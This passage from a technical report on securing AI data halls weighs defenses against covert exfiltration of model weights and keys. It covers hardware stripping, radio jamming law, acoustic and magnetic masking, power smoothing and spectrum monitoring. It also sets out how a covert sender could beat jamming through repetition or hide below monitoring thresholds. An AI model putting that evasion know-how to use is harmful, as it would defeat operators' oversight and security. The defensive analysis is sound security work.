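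Losing the indicator lights matters most when a technician has to find one failed tray among thousands of identical ones, because pulling the wrong tray can interrupt a training job. Numbered labels and a wired console can replace the locator light. Thiergart and colleagues already require two authorized people to be present in a Red Zone at all times, so one can read the label back before the other touches the tray.

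A windowless hall and a camera policy should come before taping over indicator lights. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit windows in Red Zones unless safety codes require them, in which case the windows must not open and must have radio and optical shielding. The walls then block the light, so tape protects only against a camera someone has brought or planted inside. Taping 7,200 trays against that threat is probably not worth the trouble, but taping a few key-management machines takes minutes.

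### The SL5 rule on wireless devices and cameras

A single rule in the SL5 Standard bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing equipment from Red Zones. All equipment must use wired connections, with wireless capabilities "physically removed or disabled." An operator could read that phrase as allowing a radio that is switched off in software. Malicious code with enough control could turn the radio back on, so it is safer to read the phrase as requiring the module to be removed or its connection cut.

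The rule doesn't mention speakers or indicator lights. It builds on a NIST control for conferencing equipment that is meant to prevent eavesdropping on conversations, which explains the rule's emphasis on microphones. But a speaker on a machine that holds keys is a threat even when no one in the room is talking.

Other parts of the standard make the ban harder to apply. Red Zones need motion detectors, some of which emit microwaves. Passive infrared detectors emit no signal and would satisfy both requirements. Entrances need multi-factor authentication, and a contactless badge reader is a short-range radio, so a card with a contact chip plus a PIN would fit better. The ban on cameras has the greatest drawback, because video is one of the best ways to discover tampering with a rack. MIRI relies on tamper-evident cameras for that reason. A compromise would be to put cameras in the entrance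 vestibules, facing away from the racks, with no infrared lamps and with the recorder on an isolated network.

### Ordering stripped hardware

Public examples of contracts for accelerator servers without lights, radios or speakers are hard to find. The SL5 Standard's purchasing section is the closest guide, but it mostly covers security features inside the accelerator, such as encrypted links between chips. Buyers have to negotiate those features before the chip design is final. Leaving a light or buzzer off a circuit board is much easier, because the manufacturer usually only has to change the list of parts its machines place on the board.

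RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a more thorough approach, in which facilities are built to run finished models and their critical components have as few features as possible. The facilities would have fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. RAND acknowledges that these limits make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

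A buyer of ordinary racks can adapt the standard's general purchasing rules. The contract would list the prohibited parts and make their absence a condition of acceptance. The same terms would apply to subcontractors, because a later batch might contain a substitute board with an unwanted part. Open server designs, which anyone may build, could make servers without these parts easier to order, but none seems to have been published for this purpose.

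### Parts a supplier hides

A contract can't keep out a part that the supplier doesn't disclose. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that attackers may tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation. A hidden transmitter could therefore arrive inside equipment that the data center can't run without.

Removing these components still makes inspection easier. Inspectors can question any antenna they find in a server ordered without Wi-Fi, whereas an antenna is normal in a server with a legitimate Wi-Fi module. MIRI makes a similar point about ultrasonic transducers and hidden optical fibers, which have no legitimate use in a rack.

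Ordering a special version reveals to everyone in the supply chain which machines are going to the high-security hall, so an attacker with a person in the factory would know which boards to alter. The operator could instead buy standard servers, choose them at random from the supplier's stock, and remove the unwanted parts on site. At half an hour per tray, that would take 3,600 hours for the reference hall, or about two years' work for one person. It could also void the warranty, so the operator should settle that with the manufacturer before opening any trays.

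## Radio jamming and acoustic masking

An operator who can't find or remove a sender can try to drown out its signal with noise. Jamming broadcasts radio noise, and acoustic masking hides sound under noise from loudspeakers or the room itself. Both raise the noise power at the receiver, so they work against undiscovered transmitters, as shielding does, but unlike shielding they can disturb the hall's equipment and staff. Radio jamming may also be illegal.

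### Why noise slows a sender without stopping it

In the earlier example, a 1 kHz channel with its signal 20 dB below the noise leaked a 256-bit key in 18 seconds. A jammer that raises the noise by another 20 dB cuts the capacity from 14 to 0.14 bit/s, which slows the leak to 30 minutes but doesn't prevent it.

Repetition makes this possible. If the sender repeats a bit n times and the receiver adds up the copies, the signal's amplitude grows n-fold and its power n²-fold. Random noise differs from copy to copy and partly cancels, so its power grows only n-fold:

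S/N after n copies = n × S/N

In the jammed channel, S/N is 0.0001, so combining 100,000 copies of each bit makes the signal ten times stronger than the noise. At 1,000 pulses per second, this takes 100 seconds per bit, or about seven hours for the key. Better codes come closer to the 30-minute limit. The Zigbee-type test signal in *Known-Interference Cancellation in Cooperative Jamming* (Pärlin, Riihonen and colleagues, 2025) gains about 9 dB by spreading its data in a similar way.

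The jammer also has to be far stronger than the sender. Limiting a sender with 1 GHz of bandwidth to 1,000 bit/s requires a signal-to-jamming ratio of −62 dB, so the jamming has to reach the receiver with 1.6 million times the signal's power. The table assumes that the jammer and the sender are equally far from the receiver.

| Sender's power | Jammer's power |
|---|---|
| 1 nanowatt | 1.6 milliwatts |
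| 1 microwatt | 1.6 watts |
| 1 milliwatt (a Bluetooth earphone) | 1.6 kilowatts |

Antennas radiating 1.6 kilowatts would endanger anyone standing next to them, so jamming is practical only against senders that can only transmit weakly or that keep their power low to avoid detection by a monitor.

### Noise that only the defender can predict

The noise must be unpredictable to the sender as well as to the thief's receiver. In 1983 the information theorist Max Costa proved that a sender that knows the interference in advance can adapt its signal and, in principle, lose no capacity, even if the receiver knows nothing about the interference.

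Jamming with unpredictable noise is still vulnerable to a thief with two antennas. An antenna near the jammer records mostly noise, which the thief can subtract from the recording of a second antenna near the sender. Several jammers with independent noise make this harder, because the thief needs roughly one more antenna than there are jammers.

### Listening through a jammer

Jamming also deafens the operator's own monitors. MIRI describes two ways around this.

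The operator can briefly switch off the jammer to listen for covert signals. The pause must end before the sender can notice it and fall silent. If the sender is 5 m from both the jammer and the monitor, its reaction takes at least 33 nanoseconds to arrive by radio and 29 milliseconds by sound. MIRI therefore considers pausing particularly effective against sound. However, echoes of the jamming may outlast the pause. Radio noise probably bounces around inside a steel box for longer than 33 nanoseconds, and audible noise can linger for a second in a large hall. Ultrasound fades faster because air absorbs it more strongly.

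If a jammer pauses so that a monitor can listen for covert transmissions, the thief can listen during the pauses too. Suppose a channel carries 1,000 bit/s without jamming and 0.14 bit/s with it. If the jammer is off 1% of the time and the sender transmits continuously, the thief can collect about 10 bit/s on average from the pauses. Pausing makes sense only if the monitor is likely to catch such a sender.

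The alternative is to leave the jammer on and subtract its noise, since the operator knows the waveform. MIRI cites 39 dB of suppression with ordinary radios, a figure from Pärlin and colleagues. They placed three inexpensive software-defined radios about half a meter apart on a table in an anechoic chamber, which absorbs echoes. One sent data at 2.45 GHz, one sent random noise 4 MHz wide, and one received both. In one example the data arrived 28 dB below the noise. After subtraction it was 11 dB above the remaining noise, compared with 16 dB without jamming. They could remove at most about 39 dB of the jamming because the jammer's transmitter distorted the waveform and added noise that the receiver couldn't predict.

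The same group later suppressed the jamming by about 48 dB at the receiver (Pärlin, Le Nir and colleagues, 2025, *Wideband Cooperative Jamming with Band-Limited Known-Interference Cancellation*). Coaxial cables connected the radios, so there were no echoes. The jammer and the receiver generated the same noise from a shared secret number, which an operator would have to protect like an encryption key. Suppression dropped sharply when the jamming was strong enough to overload the receiver.

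Neither setup resembles a steel box full of racks, where the receiver would have to estimate and subtract many echoes. Even 39 dB of cancellation there would not be enough by itself, because a sender could hide a signal just below the noise that remains at the monitor. If the thief's receiver picks up the signal and the jamming at the same strengths as the monitor, its signal-to-noise ratio is −39 dB, which allows about 180,000 bit/s over a gigahertz. Lowering the ratio to −62 dB would take another 23 dB, either from metal between the sender and the receiver or from a monitor that averages over long periods.

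### Jammers in the reference hall

MIRI would aim one or more directional jammers at individual racks inside each eight-rack box, with a listening antenna behind each jammer and a small metal plate between the two. The reference hall would need between 50 jammers (one per box) and 400 (one per rack).

MIRI expects jamming at useful levels to be harmless to the electronics, which is plausible but depends on distance. At d meters from an antenna that radiates P watts equally in all directions, the electric field in volts per meter is √(30P)/d. The field from a 1.6-watt jammer exceeds 3 V/m, the usual immunity test level for office computing equipment, within about 2.3 m, and reflections in a steel box would raise it further. An operator should test a full rack under jamming before ordering 400 jammers.

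These jammers would protect well against a receiver inside the hall, such as a planted device or a second compromised rack. They do little against a thief outside, because the shield weakens their noise along with the signal. If 400 jammers of 1.6 watts each spread their noise over a gigahertz around 800 MHz, then behind 100 dB of shielding their combined noise 10 m outside is about 9 dB below the thermal noise in any receiver, so the thief doesn't notice it. Behind 60 dB of shielding, it is about 31 dB above the thermal noise, which would hinder the thief but also interfere with mobile phones nearby.

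Noise on power cables avoids most of this conflict. Commercial filters don't block frequencies below about 10 kHz, so MIRI proposes injecting noise there and subtracting it at a monitor on the same cable. It expects this to cut each cable's capacity to tens of bits per second. At 20 bit/s each, the 3,200 rack cables could carry 64,000 bit/s in total, more than the 25,000 bit/s at which a terabyte would take ten years to leak. If the operator injected noise only on the hall's 20 main supplies, the total would be 400 bit/s.

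### The law on jammers, and the sealed jammer

In the United States, a bulletin for first responders from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Department of Homeland Security lists three relevant sections of the Communications Act of 1934. Section 301 requires a license or other authorization to operate a transmitter. Section 302(b) prohibits making, importing, marketing, selling or operating jammers. Section 333 prohibits willful or malicious interference with radio communications. The FCC (2020) allows no exemption for use inside a business, and penalties can exceed $100,000 per violation, according to its *CELL JAMMERS, GPS JAMMERS, and OTHER JAMMING DEVICES* (2012).

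There seems to be no ruling on whether these rules cover a jammer sealed inside a shield. Section 333 protects licensed, authorized and government-run stations, and Marcus Spectrum Solutions' *Jammer Enforcement Actions at FCC*, a commentary on enforcement, interprets it as a ban on actually jamming them. A jammer whose noise never leaves the hall does not interfere with any such station. Test laboratories also routinely generate strong radio fields inside shielded rooms. But Section 302(b) covers the device itself, so buying and running a jammer could be illegal even if no noise leaks. MIRI suggests that the enclosure may help with the legal problem but does not examine the question further. Section 302 exempts devices for the federal government's own use, so a federally run hall would be in a better legal position than a company's.

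A dispute over prisons may eventually clarify part of the law on jamming. In 2025 the FCC proposed treating smuggled phones as unauthorized, so that prisons could jam them with approved devices. A data-center operator could argue that a hidden transmitter in a server is equally unauthorized, but the proposal covers only correctional facilities. Federal tests of small-area jamming took place at prisons in Maryland and South Carolina, and a federal telecommunications agency reported in 2019 that the technology could be effective, according to Prison Legal News. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in its *Letter to FCC Regarding Combating Contraband Wireless Device Use in Correctional Facilities* (2026) that the proposal is unlawful. The wireless industry's trade group complained in February 2026 that nobody had explained how to jam without blocking legitimate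 calls, Broadband Breakfast reported. In documents that the FCC (2025) published with the proposal, one commissioner worried about formally allowing jamming equipment into the American market. The matter was still open in May 2026, when two Republican lawmakers pressed the agency to act, according to *Sen. Cotton, Rep. Kustoff Pressure FCC's Carr to Allow Mobile Phone Jamming* (2026), from the office of Rep. David Kustoff.

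British law looks stricter because the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 makes it an offense to use any apparatus for the purpose of interfering with wireless telegraphy, whether or not the signal is licensed. Read literally, it could cover jamming a hidden transmitter inside one's own building. Parliament passed a separate act in 2012 to let prisons interfere with smuggled phones, which suggests that jamming unauthorized signals needs specific permission. In the European Union, the Radio Equipment Directive requires radio equipment to avoid harmful interference, which a jammer can't do, so no one can lawfully sell one on the ordinary market. The directive exempts equipment used exclusively for defense or state security, and national laws govern the use of jammers.

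A company should get a written answer from its regulator before it designs a hall that depends on jamming.

### Masking sound

No comparable ban applies to sound. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center treats masking as a remedy for secure rooms whose walls don't block enough sound. Its normal standard allows someone outside to hear loud speech faintly but not understand it. Where the walls fall short, staff put loudspeakers or vibrating transducers on or near doors, windows and vents, and turn them up until a listener outside can't make out a conversation. The center says its acoustic rules aim to prevent accidental overhearing, not deliberate technical interception.

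That limit matters here because a recorder, unlike a human listener, can average for hours. The center also accepts noise from a tape or compact disc, which is adequate against a passer-by, but a thief can learn a repeating recording and subtract it. An operator therefore needs a generator that produces fresh random noise.

A liquid-cooled hall differs from an office in several ways:

- **The signal covers a wider band.** Speech lies mostly below 8 kHz. Guri's power-supply channel could use anything up to 24 kHz, and purpose-built transducers work at 55 to 400 kHz.
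- **The hall may already be loud.** Guri objects that jamming the whole band would disturb people nearby, which is a strong objection in an office. The fans of GB300 racks already provide much of the noise, which a fanless Vera Rubin hall would have to add back.
- **Exposure limits leave little room for more.** US rules allow eight hours a day at 90 dB(A) and halve the time for every 5 dB above that, so a technician may spend six hours at the 92 dB(A) behind a GB300 rack. Masking as loud as the fans would raise the level to 95 dB(A) and cut this to four hours, while only halving a weak sender's rate.
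- **Much of the sound travels through pipes.** Noise in the air does little to hide a signal in the coolant.

Even 20 dB of masking may achieve little against a strong source. The signal from one desktop power supply that Guri tested was 22 dB above the background at 2.5 m. Raising the background by 20 dB would leave the signal 2 dB above it, and a well-designed receiver could probably still read the signal at a few bits per second.

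Ultrasonic masking would be easier on people's hearing than audible masking. Guidelines from US industrial hygienists allow up to about 115 dB between 31.5 and 100 kHz, far more than for audible noise. But air absorbs about 3 dB per meter at 100 kHz and more than 20 dB per meter at 400 kHz, and racks cast sharp acoustic shadows, so every rack would need at least one emitter. Blocking airborne ultrasound with a metal panel is much simpler.

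Masking makes more sense on the coolant pipes. Transducers clamped to the 120 pipes just inside the hall's wall could add ultrasonic noise to the water and steel, and workers would barely notice it. The noise might replace the open tanks that MIRI proposes for breaking the water column, though no one seems to have tested this.

### Magnetic noise

Guri and colleagues suggest jamming magnetic channels with a commercial field generator that produces up to 1,000 A/m at frequencies below 1 kHz. In air, this is about 1.26 millitesla, or roughly 2,000 times the 0.6 microtesla or so that their PC's signal produced at 5 cm.

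The generator's maximum field is too strong to use near people, and it overstates how well the generator would jam at a distance. For fields between 25 and 300 Hz, international guidelines recommend at most 1 millitesla for workers and 0.2 millitesla for the public, and much weaker fields can disturb some pacemakers. If the generator used a coil of 10 cm radius, its field one meter away would be about a thousand times weaker, only twice the PC's signal at 5 cm. A thief who hid a sensor against the server would still have a usable channel.

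A wide loop around each rack would work better. A five-turn loop with a radius of half a meter, carrying one ampere, produces about 6 microtesla at its center, which is ten times the PC's signal and far below the exposure limits. An AI rack draws much more current than a PC, so its signal could be stronger and require more current in the loop. The channel threatens only keys, and slowing it across the reference hall would take 400 loops, so an operator should consider them only for machines that hold keys.

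### Emitters and failures

The table gives rough numbers for the reference hall, based on the arrangements above.

| Method | Emitters | Main hazard | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio jamming in the boxes | 50 to 400 | Errors in nearby servers; lost radio contact in a fire | Noise leaks through a bad door seal |
| Noise on the main power supplies | 60, one per phase | Overheated filters or tripped protection | A fault leaves one cable unmasked |
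| Audible masking in the air | About 100 loudspeakers | Hearing damage | Malicious code takes over a speaker |
| Ultrasonic masking in the air | 400 or more | Exposure close to an emitter | Racks cast shadows with no noise |
| Ultrasonic masking on the pipes | 120 | Disturbed flow or pressure sensors | A transducer works loose |
| Magnetic loops | 400 | Pacemakers; errors in sensitive instruments | A sensor sits closer to the server than to the loop |

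The shield already keeps fire crews' radios from reaching outside the hall, and a jammer would also stop the crews from talking to each other inside it. The operator can wire the jammers to switch off when the fire alarm sounds, but an attacker could then disable them by setting off the alarm. Monitoring should therefore continue during every alarm.

When an emitter stops, the noise disappears and a monitor can raise an alarm within seconds. A noise generator that starts repeating the same sequence after a restart is more dangerous, because the noise keeps its usual loudness and spectrum but an attacker with an old recording can subtract it. The operator can catch this fault by storing a sample from each emitter and automatically comparing new noise with it.

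## Firmware that smooths or randomizes fans, clocks and power

An operator can also hold steady the fans, clocks and power supplies already in the racks, or vary them at random to bury the data in noise. Holding them steady works better wherever the equipment allows it.

### Steady or random

The hall's power draw, with its 10 Hz of bandwidth, could carry up to about 100 bit/s if a covert signal had 1,000 times the power of the noise. If the operator cuts the signal's amplitude to 1%, its power falls by a factor of 10,000. The signal-to-noise ratio then drops to 0.1 and the maximum rate to 1.4 bit/s.

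Random variation raises N instead. Multiplying N by 10,000 would lower the capacity as much as dividing S by 10,000, but the defender can't add that much noise with the same machine. A fan's top speed limits the defender as well as the sender, so random speed changes can be about as large as the sender's but not much larger. With noise as strong as the signal, S/N is about 1 and the ceiling is 10 bit/s, seven times higher than with the steadier draw. A perfectly steady draw would reduce the capacity to zero, which no finite amount of noise can do.

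In *SATAn*, Guri (2022) masked the radio signal from a PC's drive cable by making the PC read and write at random. This lowered the signal-to-noise ratio from between 15 and 20 dB to between 3.5 and 5.5 dB. By the capacity formula, that removes only about two thirds of the data rate, because the signal was strong to begin with. The extra activity also slows the drive and may damage it in the long term.

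Pothukuchi, Pothukuchi and colleagues argue in *Maya* (2019) that a truly constant power signal "cannot be realized in practice". A controller can correct a change in power only after detecting it, so every change in the workload leaves a brief burst. They also reject simple added noise, because an eavesdropper can filter it out. Their design instead varies the power target at random, and the controller meets it by running power-hungry dummy threads or forcing the processor to idle.

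Following a random target combines the two strategies, because the tracking lowers S and the target's movement raises N. In the 10 Hz example, tracking that leaves 1% of the swing and a target that moves as much as the original signal would together cut the ceiling to 0.0014 bit/s, and sending a 256-bit key would take two days. Pothukuchi and colleagues designed the system to hide which program is running, and they assume an eavesdropper who uses ordinary power sensors, which give reliable readings only about every 20 milliseconds. A covert sender could signal faster than that. The researchers sketch a hardware controller that would react in about 10 nanoseconds, but they built only the slower one.

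### Fans and pumps

The fan channel described earlier depended on switching between two speeds, so a fixed speed stops it. But running fans constantly at full speed uses more energy and makes more noise. Fan power grows with the cube of speed, so a fan that normally turns at 70% of its top speed draws nearly three times as much power at full speed.

Locking the fans at full speed adds little to the power draw of a liquid-cooled rack. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) budgets 289 W for the fans in a rack of 36 accelerators that draws about 53 kW. At the same rate per accelerator, the reference hall's fans would draw about 230 kW, and locking them at full speed would add about 440 kW, less than 1% of the hall's power. It would also make them about 8 dB louder. If the 92 dB(A) behind a GB300 rack is the level at normal speed, technicians could spend only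 two hours a day there instead of six.

Coarse steps avoid most of that noise. If the fans have four speeds and may change once an hour, each change conveys at most 2 bits, and leaking a key takes more than five days. This holds only if one setting applies to the whole hall. If each of the 18 compute trays in a rack chose its own speed, a receiver that could tell them apart would collect 36 bits an hour and have the key in about seven hours.

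Pumps follow the same cube law. Holding them 10% faster than the load requires would raise their power by a third.

Fan control gets easier if the racks draw constant power, because their heat output is then constant too. The operator can set the indoor fans once and control the outdoor fans by the weather alone.

### Clocks

Many computers already vary their clock frequencies to meet emission rules, which limit the power a device may radiate in any narrow band. A clock running at one exact frequency concentrates its power there, so spread-spectrum clocking sweeps the frequency back and forth by a fraction of a percent. A 1.6 GHz clock that sweeps over 0.5% spreads its emission across 8 MHz. A test receiver that measures 1 MHz at a time picks up about an eighth of the power, which lowers the reading by about 9 dB.

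Spread-spectrum clocking leaves the total radiated power unchanged. The sweep is usually a simple pattern that repeats about 30,000 times a second, so a receiver that knows or learns the pattern can follow it and recover the full signal. A receiver that doesn't can still add up the power across the whole 8 MHz, but it also picks up eight times as much noise. Guri found spread-spectrum clocking on some of the machines in his memory experiments and thought it made the emissions less likely to carry data, which is true for a receiver listening at a single frequency.

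Spreading a signal over a wider band can also help the attacker. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) describes how radio engineers between the world wars began to spread transmissions over a much wider band than the data needed. This lowers the power at each frequency below the noise and hides the transmission from anyone who doesn't know the spreading pattern. The memory signal that traveled 250 m in an earlier experiment used this principle.

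Locking the clock at one frequency is a more useful policy. Processors normally change speed with the workload, and *DVFS as a Security Failure of TrustZone-enabled Heterogeneous SoC* (2019) showed that malicious code controlling a chip's clock can send data by varying its frequency. A locked clock prevents this, but a busy processor still draws more current than an idle one at the same frequency.

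The lock reduces performance somewhat, because the operator has to choose a frequency that the chip can sustain under its heaviest load. Results from lowering power limits give a rough idea of the loss. On the 100 MW-scale cluster, lowering each accelerator's limit from 1,200 to 1,000 W reduced its performance by 5% and its power by 17%. In a building with a fixed power supply, that was a gain because the operator could fit in more accelerators. NVIDIA already sells the controls. According to its *Power and Thermals*, one profile can set both the clocks and the power limits of a GB200 accelerator.

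### Smoothing built for the grid

In 2025 and 2026 the industry worked hard on steadying power draw, for reasons unrelated to secrecy. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that the power swings of a large training job concentrate between 0.2 and 3 Hz. Generators and long transmission lines resonate at some of these frequencies, so the swings could damage them. The paper compares three remedies.

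**Dummy workloads** are matrix multiplications that software runs to keep an accelerator's power up when it would otherwise idle while exchanging results. Microsoft's version, Firefly, could keep power as high as the accelerator's rated maximum and slowed the real job by less than 5%, but it had to read activity counters every millisecond, which took up a considerable number of processor cores. The 100 MW-scale cluster runs a simpler program all the time. It can draw nearly 800 W per accelerator, backs off when the real job needs the chip, and reduces performance by less than 3%. The cluster's operators report that it removed the training pulses completely, but their rack meters average over one second, so a plot based on them would not show a variation of several hertz.

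Dummy computation also wastes electricity. SemiAnalysis' *AI training load fluctuations at gigawatt scale risk of power grid blackout* estimates that this costs a gigawatt site tens of millions of dollars a year.

**Power floors** do the same job inside the accelerator. On the GB200, an operator can set how fast power may rise and fall, a minimum power while a job runs, and how long the accelerator stays at that minimum after the work stops. Choukse and colleagues tested a floor of 65% of rated power on real hardware with an artificial on-off load. They only simulated the highest floor, 90%, using power readings from a real training job, and found that it increased energy use by 10.5%. For the reference hall, that would be up to 5.7 MW of extra power. Power can still vary by at least 20% of the rating, because the accelerator may briefly exceed its rating by 10%. The feature also wears out,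 and the GB200 has a built-in counter to track its remaining life.

Energy storage absorbs the swings instead of burning power to fill them. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies with 65 joules of capacitor storage for each accelerator. The capacitors take up about half the supply's volume, charge when the accelerators draw little power, and discharge when they draw a lot. A power cap limits the rise at the start of a job, and a "power burner" in the accelerator tapers the draw at the end. NVIDIA trained a language model on a GB200 rack fitted with the new supplies and measured a 30% lower peak on the mains side. It gives no figure for the reduction in the swing.

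Larger energy stores can smooth power over longer periods. *EasyRider*, a rack power supply design, turns a millisecond-scale power drop of 80% into a decline over tens of seconds. For whole sites, SemiAnalysis reports that xAI's Colossus cluster uses Tesla's Megapack batteries, and batteries of this kind can smooth power over minutes.

Choukse and colleagues recommend combining energy storage in the racks with control in the accelerators. The storage handles the regular power swings, and the accelerators handle the start and end of a job, because smoothing those with storage would take a very large store.

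### What smoothing does to a covert signal

Ji, Pan and Xu (2026) found in *Bit2Watt* that GPU workloads can modulate a facility's power draw. The table shows how much a smaller power swing would slow a covert signal sent this way. It starts from the same signal as the first example and assumes that the noise comes from loads the smoothing doesn't touch, such as the cooling plant.

| Swing that remains | Signal-to-noise ratio | Ceiling | Time for a 256-bit key |
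|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 bit/s | 3 seconds |
| 25% | 62 | 60 bit/s | 4 seconds |
| 10% | 10 | 35 bit/s | 7 seconds |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1.4 bit/s | 3 minutes |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.014 bit/s | 5 hours |

A 90% power floor roughly matches the second row, since it cuts a swing of 80% of rated power to about 20%. The third row matches an example from Choukse and colleagues, in which a utility allows 10 MW of variation on a 100 MW job.

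A floor has another weakness, which is that it only cuts off deep drops. Code that moves an accelerator between 95% and 96% of its rated power never touches the floor, so the whole of its small signal passes. Storage is different because it acts on small changes as well as large ones. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review, gives a rule for what it can't absorb. A store of energy E can cover a swing of size ΔP for a time

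τ ≈ E / ΔP

and variations slower than 1/τ pass through. A GB300 rack has 72 × 65 = 4,680 joules. If it sheds 80% of its 135 kW, the capacitors last about 43 milliseconds, so swings slower than roughly 23 Hz get through. If a sender varies the rack's power by only 1%, the same capacitors last 3.5 seconds and should absorb everything faster than about 0.3 Hz, provided that larger swings haven't already filled or emptied them.

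| Measure | What still gets through |
|---|---|
| Power floor or dummy workload | Variation above the floor, at any frequency |
| Capacitors in GB300 racks | Large swings below about 23 Hz; 1% swings below about 0.3 Hz |
| *EasyRider*'s rack supply | Mostly changes slower than tens of seconds |
| Site batteries | Changes slower than minutes on the grid side; everything on the wiring inside the building |

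Of these countermeasures, *EasyRider* works best against a receiver on the mains. If its power supply behaves like a simple average over about 10 seconds, the ceiling falls from 100 bit/s to roughly 2 bit/s, with most of the remaining capacity below 1 Hz. At that rate, a key would still leak in about two minutes.

Storage also can't smooth variations above a certain frequency, because it reaches the rack through a converter that can't follow changes faster than its own control loop. External power filters start at 1 to 10 kHz, so a buyer should ask whether the converter's range reaches that far. If it doesn't, a covert channel can use the frequencies in between on the rack's cable.

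The table is optimistic because some of the noise that hides a compromised rack comes from the other racks, and smoothing weakens that noise too. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that even steady training produces irregular variations lasting from milliseconds to seconds, as some accelerators wait for slower ones. If every rack in the hall has the same smoothing, a single compromised rack's signal shrinks in proportion to the noise of the other 399, so their ratio stays at −26 dB. The ceiling therefore stays at 0.036 bit/s, at which leaking a key takes about two hours, with or without capacitors. It falls only when the smoothed signal drops below the noise from sources other than the racks.

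Smoothing is therefore most effective against code that controls many racks and makes them signal in unison, since their combined signal stands out above the other racks. It does nothing against a receiver near the rack, because NVIDIA's design leaves the power swings in place inside the rack and on its internal conductors, so the magnetic field around them varies as before.

The energy penalty for keeping power draw constant also varies between halls. The 10.5% figure is for a training job that runs near full power most of the time. A hall that serves trained models to users may be half idle at night, and keeping its draw constant could nearly double its energy use during those hours.

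### When the attacker controls the smoothing

Every measure above assumes that the attacker doesn't control it, and Pothukuchi and colleagues state that assumption. The assumption is weak here because this threat starts with malicious code already on the machines. On the 100 MW-scale cluster, a single software setting turns on the dummy workload, so code that can change that setting can presumably turn the workload off.

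The accelerator's own controls are only a little harder to reach. According to NVIDIA's *Power Smoothing Information*, a program with administrator rights can change the power floor, the ramp rates and the delay. An operator can also change settings through the server's management controller, which has the weaknesses described earlier. An attacker with such access could disable the smoothing or use it to transmit data, because a feature that raises and lowers power on command is a better transmitter than an ordinary workload.

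Signed firmware solves part of this problem. The manufacturer computes a hash of the firmware and signs it with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key in hardware, and a small program that nobody can alter checks the signature at every start and refuses firmware that fails. The chip must also refuse old versions, since an attacker could otherwise install a signed version with a known flaw. With attestation, the chip reports a signed hash of the firmware it started, and a separate computer compares the report with the approved version. The SL5 Standard requires both signed firmware and attestation for accelerators in a Weight Enclave. Thiergart and colleagues note that current products fall short, since the code checks on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected area of the server's main processor, and commercial designs don't try to resist physical attacks.

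A signature covers the firmware but not its settings, so correctly signed firmware will still accept a new power floor from an administrator. Signing also doesn't stop the approved workload from varying the power draw by computing more or less. Thiergart and colleagues point out that accelerators also have no way to stop an attacker from combining individually permitted operations into a leak.

An independent controller is a stronger countermeasure because the server no longer controls the settings. The most trustworthy version has no firmware, only parts that can't be reprogrammed, such as coils, capacitors and a fixed resistor that sets the fan speed. If the operator needs a programmable device, such as the charge controller in NVIDIA's power supplies, it can put the device on a network that no server can reach and require someone to turn a physical key before the settings change. A second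 meter from another manufacturer can check that the rack's power draw stays within its permitted range.

Choukse and colleagues rate rack energy storage as the remedy that depends least on the workload's developer. They present this as a convenience for cloud providers, but it is also the main security argument for choosing storage over dummy workloads and power floors. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) adds that if every rack keeps its own ramps within the limit, the whole cluster does too, so the racks don't need to coordinate over a network that an attacker might enter.

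Fans locked at one speed can't respond when a pump fails, so the rack needs a sensor that can override the lock. If the override speeds up the fans, malicious code can trigger it by overheating a chip and use the fans to send signals again. It is safer for the override to cut the tray's power and keep it off until a technician resets it.

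## Spectrum monitoring, sweeps and hardware inspection

Locking the fans at one speed also makes tampering easier to spot, because any change in speed then means something is wrong. Most signals in a data hall are harder to judge because the equipment varies all day for legitimate reasons. An operator looking for a covert channel can search for the signal itself, for a receiver or transmitter planted in the building, or for a hidden part inside a server. These searches find different things. A radio monitor misses a planted receiver, which emits almost nothing, and a memory chip that malicious code uses as a transmitter looks normal when the server is opened.

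### Learning what normal looks like

A radio monitoring system has antennas around the hall, receivers that split the spectrum into narrow bands, and a computer that records the power in each band. Over several weeks, the computer calculates the usual level and spread for each band, ideally with separate records for idle racks, training and inference. It then raises an alarm whenever a reading differs too much from the usual level. The same method works for sound, vibration and the current on a cable.

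It is hard to choose how far a reading must rise above the average before it triggers an alarm. A sensor that checks 1,000 bands once a second makes 2.6 billion comparisons a month. If the noise follows a bell curve, limiting false alarms to one a month requires a threshold about six standard deviations above the average. Noise in a real data hall has more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, because jobs start and power supplies switch, so the threshold would have to be even higher, which would let stronger covert signals pass undetected.

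If a data hall has a sensor at each of its 400 racks, and each sensor gives one false alarm a month, the hall will have about 13 false alarms a day. At half an hour each, investigating them takes nearly seven hours of staff time a day. If a real covert signal appeared once a year, staff would investigate 4,800 false alarms for every real signal, and they would probably stop taking alarms seriously.

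The operator could act only on alarms that two neighboring sensors raise within the same minute. With about 800 neighboring pairs, that would leave one false alarm every four years if errors were independent. They aren't, because a new training job changes the emissions of many racks at once. The rule would also miss any signal that reaches only one sensor.

Slow drift in the noise level can also hide a signal. If the noise in a band rises and falls by 1 dB with temperature and workload, a monitor that measures only power can't distinguish that drift from a signal a quarter as strong as the noise. Over a 1 MHz band, such a signal could carry up to 320,000 bit/s to a receiver with the same signal-to-noise ratio. The thief has an advantage over the monitor because his receiver is designed for the signal's pattern.

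In *SATAn*, Guri predicts that monitoring for the drive-cable channel will produce false alarms and a low detection rate unless the defender knows the signal's shape and modulation. Every ordinary read or write radiates in the same 6 GHz band. In *Mind the Gap*, he also attributes false alarms to other computers and screens. He gives no measured detection or false-alarm rate for either case.

An AI hall has an advantage over the offices these papers describe because its racks are nearly identical and often run the same job. The operator can compare each rack's emissions with those of the other 399 at the same moment, and a rack that radiates differently stands out even when the overall level changes. This comparison fails if the malicious code runs on all the racks.

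### Monitoring inside and outside the server

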